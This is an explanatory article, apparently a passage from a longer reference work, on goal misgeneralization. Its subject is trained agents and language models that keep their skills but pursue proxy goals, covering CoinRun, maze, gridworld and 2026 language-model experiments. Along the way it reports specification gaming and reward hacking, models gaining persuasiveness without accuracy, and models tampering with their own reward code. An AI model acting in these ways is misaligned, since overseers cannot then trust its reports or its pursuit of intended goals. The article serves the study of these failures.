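# Proxy Goals Learned from Spurious Correlations: The Goal Misgeneralization Experiments

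## Why a correct reward can leave the goal undetermined

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal there that its designers did not intend. It can occur even when the designers stated their aim correctly and the training feedback contained no errors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extended the idea to other kinds of learning system. Langosco and colleagues first called the problem "objective robustness failure", then adopted the current name from Shah and colleagues.

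Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. An agent, a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Designers generate many instances of the environment, called levels, to keep the agent from memorizing one sequence of moves. Levels can be separate mazes or stages of a game, for example. A distribution shift is a change between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

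In the video game CoinRun, agents were trained with a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward had been correct all along, because an agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

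### One training record, several goals

The intended goal was to collect the coin. Going right was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour during training. In a level with the coin at the far right, a policy that heads for the coin wherever it is and a policy that heads for the right-hand end both reach the coin and earn its 10 points. Training changes a policy only in response to the rewards it earns, so this level does not favour one policy over the other, and nor would ten thousand more levels with the coin in the same place.

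*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level never yields a training signal against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal earns less of the intended reward than is possible. An example would be a CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge that the direct route misses. The definition deliberately leaves out the converse, because training does not penalize a coin-seeking policy if it does badly at going right. The paper also proves that ordinary training can still go wrong when distinguishing levels are present but rare enough.

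This condition, in which several different policies fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification. The policy that a training run produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some of these solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the network's initial weights. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with a long-familiar one in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour that more than one function can fit. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change any choice. The ambiguity does harm when two reward functions agree on every situation observed so far but call for different behaviour in a new one.

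*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this point as a lemma. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies under every training distribution, but somewhere outside training the best policies for one are very poor for the other. Then a training method that may output any agent that is optimal in training may output one that pursues the wrong objective outside it. The proof follows almost directly from the assumption, and it shows only that this outcome is possible, not how likely it is. The lemma holds however accurate the feedback is and however large the training set, as long as the two objectives still have the same optimal policies in training.

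### Booking flights with the wrong weights

Shah and colleagues give a toy example that can be checked by hand and involves no neural network or reinforcement learning. Alice wants an assistant to book her flights. The assistant describes each flight by three features: its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1) or not (0). It then searches for three weights that always give the flight Alice picked the highest weighted sum. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights, and stops most of all. The assistant happens to find (1, −5, 2), which wrongly implies that she prefers expensive flights and night flights.

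In one training example, Alice chose a non-stop night flight of cost 7 over two one-stop flights, a night flight of cost 4 and a day flight of cost 8. Under her true weights, the chosen flight scores (−1 × 7) + (−5 × 0) + (−3 × 1) = −10. Under the wrong weights, it scores 7 + 0 + 2 = 9. It has the highest score of the three flights under both sets of weights. Suppose the assistant must then choose between two new non-stop flights, a day flight of cost 4 and a night flight of cost 9. Alice would take the day flight, but the assistant, using the wrong weights, books the night flight. Bold type in the table marks the flight that each set of weights selects.

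| Occasion | Cost, stops, night | True weights (−1, −5, −3) | Wrong weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7, 0, 1 | **−10** | **9** |
| Training | 4, 1, 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Training | 8, 1, 0 | −13 | 3 |
| After training | 4, 0, 0 | **−4** | 4 |
| After training | 9, 0, 1 | −12 | **11** |

On the example's other training occasion, Alice chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over two one-stop flights, a night flight costing 5 and a day flight costing 7. The three flights score −11, −13 and −12 under the true weights and 10, 2 and 2 under the wrong ones, so both sets of weights again predict her choice. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer, so a strong enough dislike of stops explains her choices. If *c*, *s* and *n* are the weights on cost, stops and night, her two choices require only that *s* be no greater than any of 3*c*, *n* − *c* and *n* + *c*. A sufficiently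 negative *s* meets these conditions whatever the other two weights are. One training choice between the two non-stop flights in the table would have exposed the error.

### Two definitions, and what they leave open

The assistant's goal consists of three numbers that anyone can read. Nothing in a neural network is as easy to read, so both 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization by the network's behaviour.

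Langosco and colleagues build on the work of Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who contrast two ways of explaining what a system does. One can treat it as an agent, name a reward, and suppose that it acts so as to obtain that reward. Or one can treat it as a device that follows some fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. P(τ | agent) is the probability of that record averaged over all candidate rewards, each weighted by its prior plausibility, and P(τ | device) is the same average over candidate rules. A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its trajectories there,

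P(τ | agent) > P(τ | device).

Langosco and colleagues checked whether the inequality sorts cases correctly by computing both sides for scripted trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. One script imitated goal misgeneralization by taking the shortest path to the goal's original cell, regardless of where the goal was now. The probability that an agent had produced this trajectory was 0.9999. Another script imitated a capability failure, in which a system acts incompetently and so pursues no goal well. It moved at random for 50 steps unless it stumbled on the one path it had "memorized", and its probability of agency was 0.0674. Trajectories that reached the true goal scored 0.9999, whether or not the goal had moved.

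This test is modest because no trained network produced the trajectories, and the candidate devices could react only to the kind of cell directly in front of them, which made them weak competitors for anything that crosses a grid efficiently. The inequality also gives the same 0.9999 to a policy that finds the goal anywhere and to one that walks to the wrong cell, so only the clause about low reward distinguishes them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the 2022 paper never formally defines what counts as low. Langosco and colleagues concede further limits: a useful prior over goals is hard to write down, the sums become intractable in large environments, and the scheme fits systems of several agents badly.

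Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without comparing explanations, and so need no reward function. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for instance by rewording its instructions or training it a little further. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with some other goal and not the intended one. The system need not represent any goal internally.

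The definitions disagree about some cases. A language model that answers from a few worked examples in its prompt is not receiving reward, so only the definition by Shah's group covers it. An agent that runs expertly to the right, but that no quick tuning could teach to fetch a coin, would count as misgeneralizing under the agents-and-devices test. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent was not capable of the intended goal. Their definition seems closer to the actual worry, which is about skills put to the wrong use, but it depends heavily on "quickly tuned", a phrase they describe as provisional. In the flight example, they stipulate that tuning means rewriting the three weights. The assistant therefore counts as capable of picking the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, since it has no feature for daytime legs. For a large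 network, nobody has specified how much tuning still counts as quick.

Both definitions also face an older problem with inferring goals from behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. The fact that some goal fits a system's behaviour is therefore uninformative, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that this approach can draw a principled line between agents and non-agents. Orseau and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if the goal explains its behaviour more simply than a mechanical rule would, and they accept that this judgement depends on the observer's prior assumptions. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. *Formalising the intentional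 stance 1* (2024) proposes setting aside whether a thermostat really is an agent and asking in what sense it behaves like one.

Answering that weaker question is enough for the experiments on goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues ask only for a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the optimum, and "run to the right-hand end" is such a task in CoinRun. But the attribution is not unique, because "run to the tall wall at the end" would describe the same runs, and it took a further experiment to choose between the two descriptions.

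### When a proxy goal can take hold

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and performs incompetently on new levels. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Because the agent earned high reward in training, whatever goal it appears to pursue must have correlated with reward there.

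Generating more levels is a standard remedy for agents that fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but it also teaches the skills that a misgeneralizing agent uses to pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun's training levels varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, which made the agents good at getting through levels, but the position of the coin did not vary.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since most practical problems call for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies, but together they are still not sufficient. An agent that could have learned to go right may learn to fetch the coin instead, depending mostly on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to often favour the proxy, because a proxy can be easier to learn. It may rest on simpler features, as in this case, where right is the same direction in every level but the coin can be anywhere on the screen.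 It may also bring more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that care about food and love, and meals come far more often than descendants do. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted that a learner with limited experience or computing power often collects more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. For such a learner, acquiring the proxy is not a mistake by the standard of its training. In 2022 all this was a reasoned expectation, and most measurements of which proxies networks prefer came later.

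### Specification gaming and learned search

In specification gaming, the reward is wrong because it favors something other than what the designers wanted, and the system exploits the difference. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback became more persuasive to the people who judged their answers without becoming more accurate. Langosco and colleagues offer a practical way to distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization. A system that games its specification scores highly on the reward it was trained with, while a misgeneralizing system scores poorly on that reward once the situation has changed.

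Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a system by labeling pieces of code as correct or faulty. If the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal for the training reward must reproduce them. If all the training labels are right but the engineer would misjudge subtler code, the system may learn either to judge the code or to predict the engineer, since both fit the labels. In this second case the reward is ambiguous rather than wrong, so it allows the bad result but doesn't force it.

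*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, but one system can have both problems. The paper gives the example of models trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. These models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function.

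Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in 2019 for cases where a trained model internally runs its own search for whatever scores well on an objective it represents explicitly. Shah and colleagues class it as one type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues keep the two apart because a model could search on behalf of the right objective, and a policy can pursue a wrong goal without searching. This seems the cleaner usage. Both groups agree that goal misgeneralization does not require internal search. Orseau and colleagues give a helpful example: the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without the program's tree search. It only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights. An agent's running competently to the wrong place is therefore not evidence that it searches internally.

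### Whether it is only shortcut learning

This problem may seem familiar from image classifiers, which have long relied on shortcuts, features whose correlation with the label is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf had snow around it, and the classifier then labeled any picture with snow as "wolf". It had learned to detect snow instead of wolves, much as an agent can learn to go right instead of collecting coins. Shah and colleagues include the wolf classifier among their examples and present goal misgeneralization as a subset of generalization failures.

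*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* argues that failures in which a system keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal deserve a separate name because of the harm they can cause. A system that breaks down gets stuck or acts at random, so it does harm only by accident. A system that keeps its skills can steer into harmful states that random behaviour would seldom reach. In one of the paper's environments, an agent had learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When the partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated a significant negative reward, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Showing this kind of harm requires an environment with a bad outcome that takes skill to reach. CoinRun has no such outcome. The coin is worth 10 and everything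 else 0, so an agent that runs past the coin does no worse than one that never leaves the start.

Shortcuts in reinforcement learning also differ structurally from shortcuts in classifiers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues locate the shortcut in the reward function that the behaviour appears to serve, rather than in the policy. Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning one can roughly separate an agent's understanding of how the environment works from its understanding of what earns reward, and so can ask which of them failed. It is hard to ask the same question about a classifier.

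It is less clear what these experiments imply about more powerful systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a sceptical view of goal misgeneralization, in which some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising under a weak definition, but an argument that they will disempower humanity requires misalignment in a much stronger sense. This is a fair objection to inferring catastrophe directly from video games. Marklund and colleagues provide a baseline for judging how far a failure is from catastrophe, which is the value that would have resulted had nobody deployed the agent. Performance below this baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, while performance above it is beneficial even if it is far from optimal. If not deploying an agent scores zero, the partner-following agent falls below the baseline and the CoinRun agent does not.

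## Experiments that move the goal away from its proxy

Researchers train an agent in levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require the same actions, so success in training doesn't show which goal it learned. They then test the agent in new levels where the two goals require different actions. The agent isn't trained further in these levels, because the reward there could correct its behavior, and the test would then measure how quickly it adapts. The researchers also check that the agent has kept its skills, because an agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle earns little reward whatever goal it learned.

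The founding demonstrations date from 2022. Langosco and colleagues presented theirs at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and on 7 October DeepMind (2022) published a summary of Shah and colleagues' examples.

### The coin and the invisible coin

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The agent sees the screen as pixels. It starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode (one play-through of a level). Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end.

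In the test, the coin was at a random place within the agent's reach. The agents that ran past it still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles on their way to the end of the level. This result held for several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the generated levels. Shah and colleagues posted videos of their own version, in which an agent runs past the coin and the episode eventually times out with no reward.

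An agent that just runs right will still hit some coins in its path by accident, so a score above zero is no evidence that the coin attracts it. Both teams estimated the accident rate by asking how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. If an agent collects visible coins no more often than invisible ones, seeing the coin does not affect where it goes.

The teams got slightly different results. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so the coin apparently attracted them weakly. In their replication, Shah and colleagues trained agents from ten random seeds and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The agents' average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, so almost all of it came from hitting the coin by accident.

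The difference could have several causes, which neither paper separates. The replication used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory component that the original lacked. It also used almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000, but its agents were no better at finding the coin.

### Cheese in a corner, and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues repeated the test in a maze game in which the agent, a mouse, looks for a piece of cheese. The standard game puts the cheese at a random spot, but the researchers kept it in the top right corner during training and returned it to random spots for the test. The mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

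Abdel Sadek and colleagues later repeated this maze experiment with a more direct check on skill. They also scored each trained policy using a reward for the proxy goal that was not used in training. Policies that did badly on the intended reward still seemed skilled enough to pursue the proxy in the same levels. The policies also did well in levels where the cheese was in its usual corner, so incompetence is a poor explanation of the failures.

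The corner is linked to the cheese only because the designers put the cheese there. Keys and Chests, a maze game first suggested by Matthew Barnett in 2019, has a different kind of proxy. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting keys is therefore necessary for the intended goal, although a key by itself earns no reward.

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. An agent could do well by chasing every key it saw, since there was always another chest to open with it. For the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before they opened the last chest. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It kept trying for the rest of the episode instead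 of opening the remaining chests.

This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun. The agents still opened chests, and hoarding mostly slowed them down. But the example suggests that a designer who looks only for coincidences in the training data will miss some proxies. An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that was useful when a resource was scarce, even after the resource becomes plentiful.

### When the agent changes its own situation

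Monster Gridworld, from Shah and colleagues, has a similar structure, but the environment isn't rearranged between training and test. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five apples and five shields. It gets a reward of 1 for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

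Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so preferring shields at all times worked about as well as preferring them only while monsters remained. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did shift somewhat towards apples, but less than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group.

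The training reward contained evidence against the proxy. The short-episode agents ate some apples and received reward for them, but they never received any for shields. A person could have inferred the game's goal from this record. Training did not correct the agents' excessive preference for shields because a policy with that preference already scored well.

Another of the group's environments, Tree Gridworld, has no separate test phase. An agent earns 1 for each tree it chops and learns continuously, without resets, while trees grow back more slowly the fewer are left. At first it chops so badly that chopping faster always increases its reward. It then becomes good enough to chop down nearly every tree, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered. The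 failure could also be described as a lack of experience with a bare grid, though a learner lacks experience in every new situation, and here its first mistake could be permanent.

### Following the wrong partner

The agent in Shah and colleagues' best-known example came from other researchers, who had built it to study cultural transmission, the learning of a skill by watching someone who already has it. In a three-dimensional world with obstacles, the agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost some for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order and disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

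When Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent kept following it and losing reward. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. The intended behaviour was to follow for a sphere or two, detect the penalty and start exploring. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to stop following it.

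The same agent behaved differently when its capabilities failed. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the misleading partner, it still moved skilfully through a world full of obstacles. Its training may have favoured the proxy, because the network also had to predict where the partner was relative to itself. This side task pushed the network to keep track of the partner, although no reward depended on following.

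### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave it a prompt containing ten example dialogues, in each of which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by asking for the values of the two unknown letters and then giving the result. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. For 6 + 2, however, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once all the values were known. All ten examples were also consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question before answering.

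The group lists InstructGPT, another language model, only as a possible case. Its developers had fine-tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" did as well in training as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", which would make this goal misgeneralization. However, the developers had told raters to put helpfulness above the other two aims. If those raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a polite refusal, the case is specification gaming instead. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed about such answers, so the question remains open.

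In CoinRun, the reward is a single line of code, so there can be no doubt about whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. This is harder to tell for a system trained on thousands of human judgements, because it depends on what the raters would have said about answers they never saw.

### The same test on language models

In 2026, researchers used the design again with language models trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI cites CoinRun as a precedent for the worry that a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended.

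The closest equivalent of CoinRun is an experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained open models on them with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could have earned just as much by choosing A without reading the question. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

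On 135 new, shuffled questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. Its control chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1 did not at a similar size, so parameter count alone does not predict which models are susceptible.

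The written reasoning of some models suggests that the training had not simply ruined their mathematics. These figures alone can't rule that out, because choosing A takes no skill. When one problem asked how much more one juice box cost than another, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model, used as a judge, found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the Qwen model's answers, compared with 6% for its control. A stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning gave 19% and 0%. The two measures differ widely, but both suggest that the model could often do the problem and chose A anyway.

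The habit of choosing option A also carried over to questions outside mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to choose between earning a living by honest work and by killing people. It picked killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This is one prompt and one model, and swapping the options shows that the model was following position and had no preference for the content. It is a weaker example of a misgeneralized goal than CoinRun, because "choose A" is hardly the non-trivial task that Shah and colleagues ask for.

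In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent that could search the web or run code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag resembling an entry in a web index. When they put the same tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% when the tag was absent.

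The agent's accuracy on these problems barely changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, because the agent could ignore the search results and still work out the answer. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have missed the failure. For the same reason, most of these searches did not reduce the agent's reward, so the case fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, was associated with a larger drop in accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

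In other runs, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics problems cues that suggested programming, but this produced no comparable rise in needless code on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved a lot on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, and the researchers suspect that the agent learns to rely on a cue only where it has learned to use the tool well. They ran each condition with a single random seed, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

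Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built this failure into a small model. They first taught the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy on label A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on label B from 40% to zero. The model had not lost the ability to answer, but the reward had selected for Alice's behaviour. The researchers say that their construction may not closely resemble natural failures, and they offer it as a test bed and an existence proof.

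Most of the models in these three studies have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are much less capable than the strongest current systems. The results may not hold for larger models, since the larger Qwen2.5 models were resistant, although the collapse of Llama 3.1 suggests that size is not reliable protection.

### How representative the built cases are

One clear example is enough to prove that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, and the 2022 experiments provide several. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because researchers chose most of the environments to produce the failure.

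Finding suitable examples took some effort. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, until the team made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. In one, the team expected a language model to learn from summarizing news that it should include facts about the world, and then to invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes made things up, but its behaviour looked erratic rather than like the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. The Gopher example worked almost at once. Because the published cases were selected in this way, their number doesn't indicate how often ordinary training fails.

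Two of the experiments are less artificial than the rest, because nobody created the coincidence between goal and proxy in order to produce a misgeneralizing agent. The standard version of CoinRun, which comes from a suite designed to encourage robust generalization, already has the coin at the far end, so the researchers had to alter only the test levels. The sphere-visiting agent came from a project with other aims. The tests were still harsh, since few agents would happen to meet a partner that is always wrong.

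Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice. They propose measuring this by varying features that stayed constant during training and counting what fraction lead to a misgeneralized goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later reported similar systematic work, with more than 100 training sequences and over 250 new maze environments.

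## What decides which proxy is learned

When the coin in CoinRun always lies against the end wall, "go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the coin" all earn full reward. Which of these an agent learns depends on its network, its training method and chance. Researchers have studied these influences by looking inside trained agents and by training hundreds of agents with small variations.

### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

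Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses the moves and a critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so one might expect them to learn the same proxy.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although this method could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

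They then made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right instead of seeking the wall, which the critic had learned to value. This is likely because episodes ended at the coin during training, so the actor never had to learn where to stop.

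An agent's critic therefore does not reliably show which goal the agent's behaviour serves. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one.

It is also unclear whether such an agent represents the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert that could find coins anywhere. A version that received the game screen as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does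 not capture the coin. This evidence is indirect, and an earlier layer might still contain information about the coin that later layers discard.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so position could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (102 runs). It seemed to have learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

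Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. In many of the original runs, the agent probably couldn't see the red line. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

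"Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning" trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze where the shapes stayed visible. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

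The explanation is that the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone, and training favours neither. An agent that relies on the red channel will detect a yellow gem more easily than a green line. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both, and may then choose the line for its shape.

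To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too.

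Another result does not fit the explanation well. A red line on a black background appears in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it not to misgeneralize. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, and the researchers say they do not know why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single-channel colour. Searching this many measurements will turn up some oddities, so "1 in 500" is not the rate of any particular failure. But each agent played 1,000 levels per pair, so a strong preference is unlikely to be noise. A developer who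 trains only a few agents could easily miss a goal that the same procedure occasionally produces. The experiments do not show whether such differences come from the initial weights or from the training levels.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

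The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three features of the maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
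- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The greater any of these distances, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The first contributed most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The third is odd, because the time it takes to reach the cheese depends on the number of steps, not on the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. They are less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of the effect of steps, and it was weak or absent in some of the other networks they examined.

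About halfway through the network, its activity is divided into 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. These channels might have had no effect on behaviour, so the researchers ran the network on one maze and replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place, the mouse should act as if it had moved.

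Across 200 mazes, swapping in activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, but the 11% shows that they carry other information too. A second comparison, averaged over all squares, gave a smaller difference, with move probabilities changing by 1.26% when the researchers ignored the position of the cheese and by 0.88% when they matched it.

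The team could also steer the mouse by raising a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

This network therefore represents the cheese even when it heads for the corner. It has at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which it pursues. It may differ from the CoinRun agent because the cheese's position varied a little during training, so tracking the cheese helped the mouse collect it, while the coin's position never varied. Two networks trained with the cheese in a smaller region, at most two squares wide, did not pursue cheese outside the top right region at all.

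### How earlier goals survive later training

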